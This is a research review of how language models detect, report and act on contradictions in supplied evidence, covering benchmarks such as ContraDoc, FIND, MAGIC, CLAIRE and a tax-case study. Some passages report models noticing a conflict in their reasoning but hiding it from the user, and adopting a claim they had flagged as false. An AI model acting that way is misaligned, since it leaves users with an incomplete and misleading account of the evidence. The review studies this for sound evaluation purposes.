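# Whether language models notice contradictions in the evidence they are given

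## What counts as a contradiction in evidence, and what should a model do about it?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, and people now use these models to do much of their reading. A lawyer pastes in a bundle of contracts, an investigator pastes in access logs and witness statements, and a search assistant fetches ten web pages and writes an answer from them. Material given to the model in these ways is supplied evidence, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Much of the research on conflicting evidence deals with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program retrieves documents and the model then answers from them.

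The evidence given to a model often contradicts itself. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even though the questions were unambiguous. A model may point out the conflict, or it may adopt one side without telling the reader (silent resolution). Silent resolution is hard to catch because the answer looks just like one written from consistent documents.

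### Contradictions and things that resemble them

A contradiction consists of two or more statements that cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. The annotators' guidelines in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) give a clear example: Mary is on holiday in Florida, and Mary is at the office, working. Even here, the reader has to assume that both sentences are about the same Mary at the same moment. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark that grades contradictions inside models' own answers, states such assumptions as explicit conditions. Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, share the same circumstances, time and way of measuring, and the text neither withdraws one of them nor offers one merely as an alternative.

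If two conflicting statements date from different times, the later one is usually an update. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of question answering over company documents, includes a memo that sets an event for 28 October and a website notice that moves it to 29 October. Its scoring guide gives no credit to an answer with only the earlier date and full credit to one that says there is a conflict and lists both dates. The earlier date alone is wrong, but since the notice reschedules the event, the most useful answer would be 29 October, perhaps with a remark that the memo is out of date.

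A difference in detail is not a contradiction either. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of conflicting search results, gives the example of the Titanic's sailing date, for which "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" are both correct. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) likewise excludes differences of wording, emphasis, tone and detail from its definition of conflict, but the distinction can be hard to apply. The paper's own example of a conflict pairs an administration's claim that a policy would reduce household costs with the administration's admission that the policy could raise costs for some households. Both statements can be true if most households save money and a few pay more.

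Ambiguous names can make statements about different things seem to contradict each other. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history. Incompatible opinions can also be reported without contradiction. If one author thinks humans are fundamentally good and another thinks they are evil, a summary that attributes each view to its author is consistent, because it reports only what each of them believes.

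A determined reader can find a way for nearly any two statements in ordinary language to both be true. For example, "Mary is in her office" and "Mary is in Florida" are compatible if her office is in Florida. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) therefore adopted a looser standard than strict impossibility, under which two texts are contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. The field began with tests on pairs of sentences, such as the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) points out that SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same event, and that without this assumption a pair labelled contradictory can turn out to be unrelated.

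### Which response suits which conflict

The right response depends on why the sources differ. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries, each with about nine results, and had expert annotators sort them into five types. Two annotators worked independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the outcome. For each type, Cattan and colleagues specify the response a sensible person would give.

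| Type | Queries | Example | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, with no air of uncertainty |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving? (It depends on the city.) | Combine the partial answers without staging a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Set out the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
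| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (Pages give 35, 37 and 38.) | Prefer the most recent figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date of the finale.) | Disregard the inaccurate page and answer from reliable ones |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. By that test and the definition above, most of the collection contains no outright factual contradiction. Outdated pages were correct when they were written. Misinformation, the type in which one page is false, accounts for only five queries, probably because search engines demote such pages.

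The desired response to misinformation is to resolve the conflict without mentioning it. In the *Prison Break* case, the desired answer gives the premiere date and doesn't mention the mistaken page. That is reasonable here because the other results expose the error: one of them lists both the premiere and the finale. It would be a bad rule for an investigator's file in which nothing shows which record is false. The conflict may be the most important thing in that file, and the appropriate response is closer to the one in the table for disputed research, which presents both sides without choosing between them.

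Models often misidentify the type of conflict. The best model in the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the correct type 65.3% of the time. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 406 of the queries in October 2026, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0%. Because there were few examples of misinformation, the researchers also took 96 queries with consistent sources and rewrote one source in each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these altered sets as misinformation. It gave 71.9% of them some label other than "no conflict", but it also did this for 25.0% of the unaltered sets.

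### Contradictions that no pair of statements reveals

A reader can see an explicit contradiction by comparing two passages directly, while an implicit one appears only after inference. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary for their ContextConflict dataset between one inferential step and two. *WikiContradict* (2024), a collection of conflicting Wikipedia passages, has an example in which one passage uses the word "monotypic" and another the phrase "species to species". To notice the conflict, a reader must know that "monotypic" implies a single kind and work out that "species to species" implies several.

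Contradictions also differ in where they lie. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, separate contradictions within one document from those between two, and add a "conditional" type, in which a third document makes two compatible ones contradict each other. For example, one document states that the Smith family always holidays somewhere tropical in winter, and another that they ski every winter. Both can be true until a third document adds that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. Two expert annotators, who saw only material built to contain contradictions, recognised 84 of 100 cases of the first two types and 17 of 40 conditional ones. They may have missed some because the generated documents did not actually contradict each other. In one conditional example printed in the paper, the first and second documents are identical, so the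 third cannot bring them into conflict.

The same structure can arise in an investigation. Suppose someone copied a confidential file from Dana's workstation at 18:20, and three records contain evidence about who did it.

- A door record has Dana leaving the office at 18:02.
- A workstation log shows her at the office keyboard at 18:20.
- A guard's report states that after leaving she did not re-enter until 08:55 the next day.

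Any two of these can be true. The door record and the workstation log fit together if she came back before 18:20. The door record and the guard's report fit if she went out at 18:02 and stayed away all night, and the log and the guard's report fit if she was still at her desk at 18:20 and went home later. But no history fits all three. She would have to go out at 18:02, stay out until morning, and sit at the keyboard eighteen minutes after going out. (This takes the guard's words to cover every exit that evening. If the guard meant only her last one, she could have gone out, returned, typed and left again.)

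A set of statements $S$ is inconsistent when it contains a statement $s$ whose negation follows from the rest, in symbols $S \setminus \{s\} \models \neg s$. *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification* (Chadalapaka, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to define a continuity error in a story. In Dana's case, the door record and the guard's report together entail that she was not at the keyboard at 18:20, which negates the log. But any of the three could be chosen as $s$, so logic shows that at least one is false without showing which. The door record and the log entail that she re-entered that evening, which negates the guard's report, and the log and the guard's report entail that she had not gone out at 18:02, which negates the door record.

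The three records form a minimal inconsistent set, which *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) defines as an inconsistent set with no smaller inconsistent set inside it. Such sets can have many more than three members. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any $N$ of at least three, there is a set of $N(N-1)/2$ statements in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is inconsistent. For example, if a building runs two shifts and each of three guards works one, then "Ann and Ben worked different shifts", "Ben and Cy worked different shifts" and "Ann and Cy worked different shifts" cannot all be true, though any two can. With ten guards and nine shifts, there are 45 such statements.

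He and colleagues also describe chains in which every link affects whether the whole is consistent. For example, a log might record each hour whether someone flipped a switch, with a final entry showing the switch back in its starting position. The log is consistent exactly when the number of flips is even, so changing any one entry changes whether the log is consistent.

A program that compares statements two at a time will therefore miss some contradictions, including Dana's, however well it judges each pair. Comparing more at a time takes many more calls to the model. Twenty documents make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each would need its own call. Splitting the file in half and checking each half separately can also miss contradictions, because the conflicting records may be in different halves.

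An accusation can read smoothly even when it contradicts the evidence. It could say that Dana left at 18:02, slipped back in once the floor was quiet, copied the file at 18:20, and walked in at 08:55 the next morning as though nothing had happened. This story uses a detail from every record, even the guard's 08:55, and omits only that she had not re-entered in between. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this effect in *LegalWiz* by planting contradictions in synthetic legal documents. They rejected any result that had become noticeably less predictable to a language model, because predictability is a standard proxy for fluency. Human reviewers rated the documents 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and detected the contradictions in 43% of cases.

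### Finding, reporting, doubting and declining

A model that receives Dana's three records may find the contradiction, report it, lower its confidence, and decline to draw a conclusion. These are separate behaviours, and a model that does one may not do the next.

To find a contradiction, a model must pick out the related statements and then judge that they conflict. Hossain and Karmaker observed that even small models judged conflicts fairly well when given the relevant sentences side by side, but did much worse when they had to extract the pairs from two full narratives. It also matters whether the model was asked to look for contradictions. Detection on request means finding one when asked, while unprompted reporting means mentioning one during a different task, such as naming whoever copied the file.

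A model may notice a contradiction but leave it out of its answer. The clearest demonstration comes from a related problem, in which documents conflict with what the model learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, compared five models' reasoning traces, the working text a model writes before it answers, with the short justifications they gave the user. Gemini and two openly downloadable models flagged the conflict considerably more often in the reasoning than in the justification. Claude showed the reverse pattern, so a reasoning trace can also omit conflicts the model has noticed. Some scoring schemes do not separate noticing a conflict from telling the user about it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as identified if the model acknowledges it in either its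 reasoning or its answer, so a model can get credit for a conflict that is not mentioned to a user who reads only the answer.

A model can report a conflict without becoming less confident. It may write that the records disagree and still put the chance that Dana did it at 95%, or it may hedge more heavily without telling the reader why. Confidence can also be measured in two ways, and one measure can change without the other. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in words or as a number, while token-probability confidence is what researchers read from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Whether confidence should fall depends on how much the conflict matters to the question. The conflict over Dana's movements matters a lot for who sat at the keyboard but very little for whether someone copied the file.

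Abstention, or declining to conclude, is a further step, because a model with real doubts can still give the answer it finds most likely. Luo and colleagues found that some models, most visibly Gemini and Qwen, flagged a false claim and then adopted it anyway. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested abstention by inserting contradictory facts into tax cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. They told models to return a tax figure, or "null" if the facts did not determine one. The four models that were accurate on clean cases abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory ones. When asked to check the facts for consistency, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictory cases. The experiment separates detection from abstention, but it does not test reporting because the answer format left no room for a comment.

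In Dana's case, a good answer would do all four. It would say that the three records cannot all be right and explain which records together rule out another. It would add, without naming a culprit, that the door record's time may be wrong, someone else may have been using her login, or the guard's account may be mistaken.

### The basic measures

Recall is the share of real contradictions that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false-flag rate is the share of consistent inputs that it flags. Liu and colleagues' detector had a recall of 90%, a precision of 98% and a false-flag rate of 2.3% on a test set in which a little over half the items contained a contradiction. Precision depends on how common contradictions are. If only one item in a hundred contained a contradiction, the same detector would find about 90 of the 100 contradictions in 10,000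 items and raise about 225 false flags, so its precision would fall to 29%.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. When Khatri and colleagues had eleven fast classifiers name the conflict type, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points, and seven of the eleven were overconfident. An average over all cases can also hide that a model is well calibrated on consistent evidence but badly overconfident on contradictory evidence.

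## How many contradictions do models find when told to look for them?

When told to look for contradictions, models find anywhere from under 10% to nearly 90% of them, depending on how long the material is, how many places the model must compare, and how the question is asked. The results vary this much even though detection should be easiest when the prompt tells the model exactly what to look for.

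### Within one document

In *CONTRADOC* (2023), Li, Raheja and Kumar assembled the first human-checked collection of self-contradictory documents from several kinds of writing. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, pick statements out of news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles and write a contradictory version of each. A program put one such version into each document, either as an addition or in place of the original, and threw out edits that made the text noticeably less fluent. Annotators then confirmed that the result contradicted itself. The collection has 449 contradictory documents and 442 others for comparison. All of them are short, between 100 and 2,200 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words.)

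GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but its score depended heavily on the prompt. When asked only whether a document contradicted itself, it flagged 8% of the contradictory documents. When it also had to quote the conflicting sentences, it flagged more of them and picked out the right sentence in 36% of all the contradictory documents, while wrongly flagging about 5% of the others. When the prompt stated that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, GPT-4 listed the altered sentence 70% of the time, compared with 16% for five sentences chosen at random. It could therefore often find the right sentence in documents it would otherwise have judged consistent. Llama 2, an openly downloadable model, had the opposite bias, flagging 95% of the contradictory documents and nearly all the others.

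The 70% somewhat overstates how well models find contradictions. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) notes that ContraDoc marks only one sentence per document as evidence. A model therefore got credit for naming the altered sentence even if it couldn't identify the sentence that conflicted with it, and an altered sentence may stand out for its wording alone.

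GPT-4 picked out the altered sentence in 82% of Wikipedia articles, 66% of news articles and 62% of stories. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the kinds of contradiction in each. GPT-4 caught 88% of contradictions involving numbers and 85% of plain negations, but only 50% of those involving emotions, which occurred in 40% of the stories and 5% of the Wikipedia articles. In their example of an emotional contradiction, a rescue team searches for a boy "worriedly" in one version of a sentence and "happily" in the other. Moods change, so this is a weak contradiction, and some of GPT-4's misses on stories may have been reasonable readings.

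Professionals check documents much longer than 2,200 tokens, which is only a few pages. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIND, a benchmark built from these longer documents. Its 375 test documents come in equal numbers from five sources: US labour statistics reports, credit analyses of bond deals, companies' quarterly filings, disclosures by local governments that borrow money, and old non-fiction books. The median length is 35,000 tokens, and a quarter of the documents exceed 78,000. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each document by hand. Creating, marking up and reviewing each one took two hours on average.

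Of the inserted errors, 204 are numeric. In one, a school district's table gives total enrolment as 5,155, but its rows add up to 5,208. Another 108 are structural, such as a sentence about part-time workers that refers to a table about occupations. The remaining 63 are conceptual. In the paper's example, a document lists revenue due in more than a year as a short-term liability, which conflicts with accounting practice but not with any other passage quoted from the document. FIND therefore includes some errors that are not strictly contradictions, such as misdirected cross-references and breaches of convention.

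The prompt asks the model to list every inconsistency that matters, quote the passages involved and explain the problem. Lovering and colleagues scored the quotations and the explanations separately, but their main score is simpler. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared each item on the list with the inserted error and decided whether they were the same. On 200 responses its decisions matched human ones almost perfectly. If $\lambda$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the score over a set of documents $S$ is

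$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{D \in S}\ \max_{\hat{I} \in M(D)} \lambda(\hat{I}, I_D)$$

where $I_D$ is the error inserted into document $D$ and $M(D)$ is the model's list. One match anywhere on the list is enough, so the score is the recall of inserted errors, and a model loses nothing by listing more suspicions. GPT-5 listed 3.2 per document on average and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 5.1.

| Source | Mean length (tokens) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
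|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 10,000 | 87% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Credit analyses | 12,000 | 67% | 71% | 49% | 49% |
| Quarterly filings | 63,000 | 73% | 61% | 57% | 20% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 45% | 40% | 23% |
| Local government disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| All | 63,000 | 64% | 61% | 53% | 39% |

The four models score about the same on the short labour reports but very differently on the long documents. After allowing for source and type of error, Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores each fell by 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens. This is a correlation, and length clearly isn't the only factor, because GPT-5 did better on the quarterly filings than on the much shorter credit analyses. The experts tended to put errors early in the document, on average 30% of the way through, so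 the effect of position remains mostly untested, especially for errors near the end.

GPT-5 found 68% of the numeric errors, 70% of the conceptual ones and 54% of the structural ones. Its lower rate on structural errors was no longer statistically significant after controlling for length and source, but most of the other models also did worst on structural errors.

All the models in the table date from 2025. GPT-5 was still the best model Lovering and colleagues reported when they published the study at a conference in July 2026. Current models would probably do better than 64%, but there appear to be no FIND scores for newer models.

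GPT-5 also reported many problems that the experts had not inserted. Lovering and colleagues had these suggestions graded for 25 documents from each source. The graders judged 52.5% to be real inconsistencies and a further 14% to be useful comments. On 50 research papers about language processing, they judged 136 of 196 suggestions to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. For example, one paper's table listed a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 score of 63.66. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both. None of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

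These precision figures are somewhat uncertain because the graders often disagreed. The financial experts initially agreed on 58.8% of the items, and the two researchers who graded the papers initially agreed on 67.8%. They settled the rest by discussion.

### Do inserted errors stand in for real ones?

Researchers insert errors because measuring recall requires knowing the total number of contradictions, which nobody knows for an ordinary document. For example, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a search for real inconsistencies in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The study gives the number of inconsistencies each method reports, the share that people confirm, and the cost of each confirmed one, but these figures don't show how many inconsistencies the methods missed.

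Lovering and colleagues tested models more directly, on real errors that people had already found. One set contained 45 financial reports in which analysts had spotted mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, finding 11% of them, or about five, while GPT-5 found 7%. The other set contained 25 research papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version, and GPT-5 found 12 of these inconsistencies.

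The large drop on the financial reports may be due to the kind of error rather than to the errors being real. Most were wrong totals in long tables, and demonstrating one meant citing 19 places in the document on average, compared with about five in FIND. A fairer test would insert wrong totals into equally long tables. The score on the research papers, 48%, is closer to the main score of 64%, and with only 25 papers the two are not reliably different. The errors in those papers may also have been easier to find than usual, because the papers' own authors had found them and because the corrected versions could have been in GPT-5's training data. Inserted errors are therefore a poor guide to how models handle large tables, though they may be a fair guide to how models handle prose.

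Tests that insert errors can also make models look worse than they are. To measure false flags, researchers need documents without contradictions, and they usually use unaltered ones. But if over half of GPT-5's extra suggestions on professionally prepared documents were real, some unaltered documents in other tests presumably contain contradictions too, and a model that reports one is marked wrong.

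Precision on real material also depends on how serious a problem must be to count. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to audit the instructions, data and scoring code of tests for AI agents. On one of these tests, BIXBench, GPT-5.4 reported 78 problems that matched no known defect. Only five were concrete contradictions that would change an answer, and those five were unconfirmed. Gemini's figure was four out of 79. Many of the rest were generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the test already supplied. Lovering and colleagues counted any genuine inconsistency, however small, which helps explain why their figures are much higher. Even so, reviewing all the findings took under an hour per benchmark.

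### Across several documents

The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of documents. A set of $N$ documents contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs and $N(N-1)(N-2)/6$ triples. Doubling a set from 20 documents to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780 and the number of triples from 1,140 to 9,880. Checking only the pairs takes less work but would miss a contradiction like Dana's, which shows only when three records are compared.

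False flags also add up. Liu and colleagues' detector had a false-positive rate of 2.3% on single items. If a detector wrongly flagged consistent pairs at the same rate, it would raise about four false alarms in a 20-document file with no contradictions, which contains 190 pairs. If its mistakes were independent, about 99% of such files would get at least one false alarm.

A program can reduce the number of comparisons by pairing each sentence only with the sentences most similar to it. Hossain and Karmaker tried this on pairs of narratives about the same event or topic. When a sentence had a conflicting counterpart in the other narrative, the most similar sentence was that counterpart 37% of the time, and the five most similar included it 80% of the time. A shortlist of five would therefore miss a fifth of the contradictions before any model had judged them. For sentences with an agreeing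 counterpart, the figures were 63% and 92%.

The same study found that contradictions are harder to find than to recognise. Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the 14 openly downloadable models tested, had an F1 score of 87 out of 100 when it only had to judge whether two given clauses conflicted. It scored 75 when it was given the relevant clauses from each narrative and had to match them up, and 49 when it had to extract the conflicting pairs from the full narratives. The smallest model, Qwen-3-0.6B, scored 59 on given pairs and 1 on full narratives.

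Failing to notice conflicts explains only part of that drop. Hossain and Karmaker examined 300 of Gemma's errors across all their tasks, which also included extracting agreements and unique details. In 23% of them, the model had identified relevant content but copied the wrong stretch of text or reworded it. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes, because a pilot had suggested that these produced long reasoning without better extractions.

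Putting all the documents into one prompt and asking about them together takes less compute. Gokul and colleagues tested this with 1,867 sets of documents, 700 of which contained no planted contradiction. Claude 3 Sonnet, when told to think step by step, had the highest recall, at 57%, and wrongly flagged about 5% of those 700 sets. Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 54% without that instruction and wrongly flagged about 8%. The two smaller models did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching a recall of only 1% without the instruction.

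Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to detect, with a best score of 89%. No model scored above 46% on contradictions inside a single document, even though the contradictory sentence comes right after the original in the published examples. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one document against itself. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, because it asked whether "the documents" contained conflicting information, which a model could take to mean conflicts between them.

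Scores for contradictions that need three documents generally fell in between. Some of those cases may not be contradictions, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models would catch a case like Dana's.

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) has better data on contradictions that need several steps of inference, although each case involves just two passages. A model wrote new facts that conflicted, sometimes only indirectly, with simple facts from a large database. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the town of Novo Jardim. In the conflicting version, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, and Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. These facts conflict with the original only if the reader combines them and assumes that a town lies in only one state. After people had filtered out trivial and incoherent cases, a model turned the facts into prose. Of the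 resulting 1,080 pairs of passages, 588 require this kind of inference.

| Model | Said that there was a conflict | Located every conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 38% |
| o1 | 68% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 17% |

The second column is the better guide because every pair in MAGIC contains a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% in the first. On average, the models did worse on both measures when the conflict took several steps of reasoning to find or the passages were longer. When a pair contained more conflicts, the models were more likely to detect that there was one but less likely to locate all of them.

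The result for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, surprised the researchers. It often answered "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. In one example they give, one passage says that A consists of B, and the other says that A has C and that B is not part of C. Those statements are compatible if B and C are separate parts of A. Some of the answers MAGIC counts as misses may therefore come from o1 using a stricter standard of contradiction than the benchmark does.

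### Contradictions already in real collections

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in Wikipedia, which is too large for any model to read at once. Their system, CLAIRE, takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of it for anything that contradicts that fact. It alternates between searching and judging, so it can use what it has read to choose the next search. It also looks up background information to distinguish people or places with similar names, then gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a contradiction is.

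The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, did contradict another passage. They describe 3.3% as a minimum because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions, but with only 23 confirmed cases, the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%. A more cautious minimum is 1.6%, which would still be tens of millions of facts across the encyclopedia.

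Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect tests that use it as the source of truth. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking benchmark in which a model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Semnani and colleagues estimate that another part of Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. A model that finds the contradiction and rejects the claim is marked wrong.

To measure detection, the researchers built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts, of which 331 are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. More than half of the contradictions involve numbers, and 42% of those are off by one, often in a date. The best automatic system, CLAIRE, reached an AUROC of 75.1%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen contradicted fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would give 50%.

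The way the facts in WikiCollide were selected and labelled could make that score too low or too high. An initial 89,300 facts were filtered down to those that looked as though something might contradict them, so even the consistent facts are harder than average to judge, which lowers the score. But the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered. If CLAIRE never retrieved the contradicting page, they could easily have labelled the fact consistent, and CLAIRE's missed contradiction would then have counted as a correct answer.

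Mismatches also arise naturally in medical records. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, compared 105 clinical notes with the hospital's tables of measurements, prescriptions and diagnoses. This takes more than matching numbers, since a note may describe a patient's condition while the tables hold only the readings it is based on. Annotators checked 8,042 items mentioned in the notes and marked 2,195 as inconsistent with the tables. In discharge summaries, the share was 42%. Many of these mismatches may not be contradictions, however, because an item also counts as inconsistent when the tables contain no record to support it.

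The researchers' system splits each note into sections, picks out the items to check and queries the tables. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found and correctly labelled 73–80% of items, depending on the type of note, under lenient grading and 65–73% under strict grading. An earlier system using the same model scored 28–49% under lenient grading. Most items are consistent with the tables, so these figures do not measure the share of mismatches the system caught. The researchers also examined 100 errors from each of four models, and the most common error for every model was reaching a verdict before searching the tables far enough.

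### How people compare

People are not reliable at this task either. Li and colleagues gave human annotators 150 of their documents, half of them contradictory, and asked whether each contradicted itself and where. The annotators located 27% of the contradictions, while GPT-4 located 35% in the same documents. The annotators also wrongly flagged 13% of the documents without contradictions, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that the annotators lost track of details in the longer documents. Other annotators had earlier checked the same kind of material with the two conflicting sentences highlighted, which made the task easier. So people too may have more trouble finding the two sentences than judging whether they conflict.

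Li and colleagues cite Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) and a 1993 study by Graesser and McMahen as evidence that people also struggle to spot contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart. In ContraDoc, however, GPT-4 picked out 89% of the altered sentences when the contradiction spanned more than four sentences and only 51% when it lay within a single sentence. The researchers had expected the reverse, and they suspect that the types of contradiction differed between the two groups. ContraDoc's documents are also short, so even its most widely separated statements are much closer together than they could be in a 100-page filing.

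People sometimes miss contradictions that require no inference. Gokul and colleagues' two expert annotators missed one in which a sentence states that a basketball player entered his league's all-time top five scorers on 26 February 2017, and the next sentence states that he did not do so on that date. The contradictions in LegalWiz, more than half of which reviewers missed, may have been harder to spot because the documents were built to read smoothly.

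Professional auditors take far more time and care than hired annotators. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in a financial report takes four hours on average, and that large teams spend weeks on a single annual filing. GPT-5 took about a minute and a half per document in FIND. But no auditors in that study searched for the inserted errors without knowing where they were, so it doesn't show whether a careful professional would beat GPT-5's 64%. The models of 2025 did poorly on errors that analysts had found in published reports, which suggests that professionals still caught some errors that models missed, at least in long tables.

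Models and people also miss different errors. Lovering and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a late draft of their own paper. They had planted one error in it, a sentence giving the best models' recall as about 55% when the table showed 64% and 61%. Only Gemini found it. Together, the models also found five real problems that the researchers had not noticed.

Semnani and colleagues designed CLAIRE around a similar division of labour. In preliminary studies, they had found that people are generally good at judging whether two passages conflict but slow to find the pages worth comparing. They gave eight experienced Wikipedia editors two half-hour sessions, each with a different article known to contain several inconsistencies. In one session, the editors used a browser extension that highlighted possible inconsistencies flagged by CLAIRE and linked to the evidence. In the other, they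 could use any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. With only eight editors, the size of the gain is uncertain. On an ordinary article, where most facts are consistent, they would also have had more false alarms to dismiss for each real contradiction.

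## Do models report a contradiction when asked only for an answer?

When a user asks only for an answer, models usually give one without mentioning the contradiction, even if the same model would find it when told to look. In the tests below, all the evidence is in the prompt.

### The same tax cases, solved and then checked

The tax study by Sadowski and Chudziak, from September 2026, is especially useful because it tested the same models on the same contradictions under two different instructions. The researchers started with 91 short cases about US federal income tax, each of which describes a taxpayer and asks how much tax is due. They made 108 contradictory versions from 59 of these cases, each by adding one sentence that negates a stated fact. Of the added sentences, 49 concern marital status, 38 joint or separate filing, and 21 dependants. Each is at least one sentence away from the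 fact it negates, and the researchers reviewed every version by hand. They also made 78 versions that lack a figure needed for the calculation, such as the taxpayer's income.

In one of the original cases, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her spouse Bob had no income, and the two file separately. GPT-5 mini correctly answered that Alice owes $6,621. When the researchers replaced her pay with a statement that she had income, without giving the amount, the model declined to answer. When they restored the amount and added a sentence saying that Alice and Bob file jointly, contradicting the statement that they file separately, the model again answered $6,621.

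The models received the tax statute, the case and the question, and could return only a dollar figure or "null". The table shows averages over three runs. A figure counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true tax.

| Model | Correct on clean cases | Abstained when a fact was missing | Abstained on a contradiction | Gave the clean-case answer despite the contradiction | Flagged the contradiction when asked to check |
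|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The four accurate models gave the clean-case answer on 63–76% of the contradictory cases and rarely abstained. On the rest they gave a different figure. They may have used the added sentence instead of the original one, or miscalculated.

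The other two models' results are harder to interpret because both got most of the clean cases wrong. Neither model reasons step by step before answering, and the answer format left no room to work through the arithmetic. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute Claude's 43% abstention rate on contradictory cases to general uncertainty, since its errors were about as large on those cases as on clean ones. But Claude abstained on only 16.5% of clean cases, so the contradictions probably made it abstain more often.

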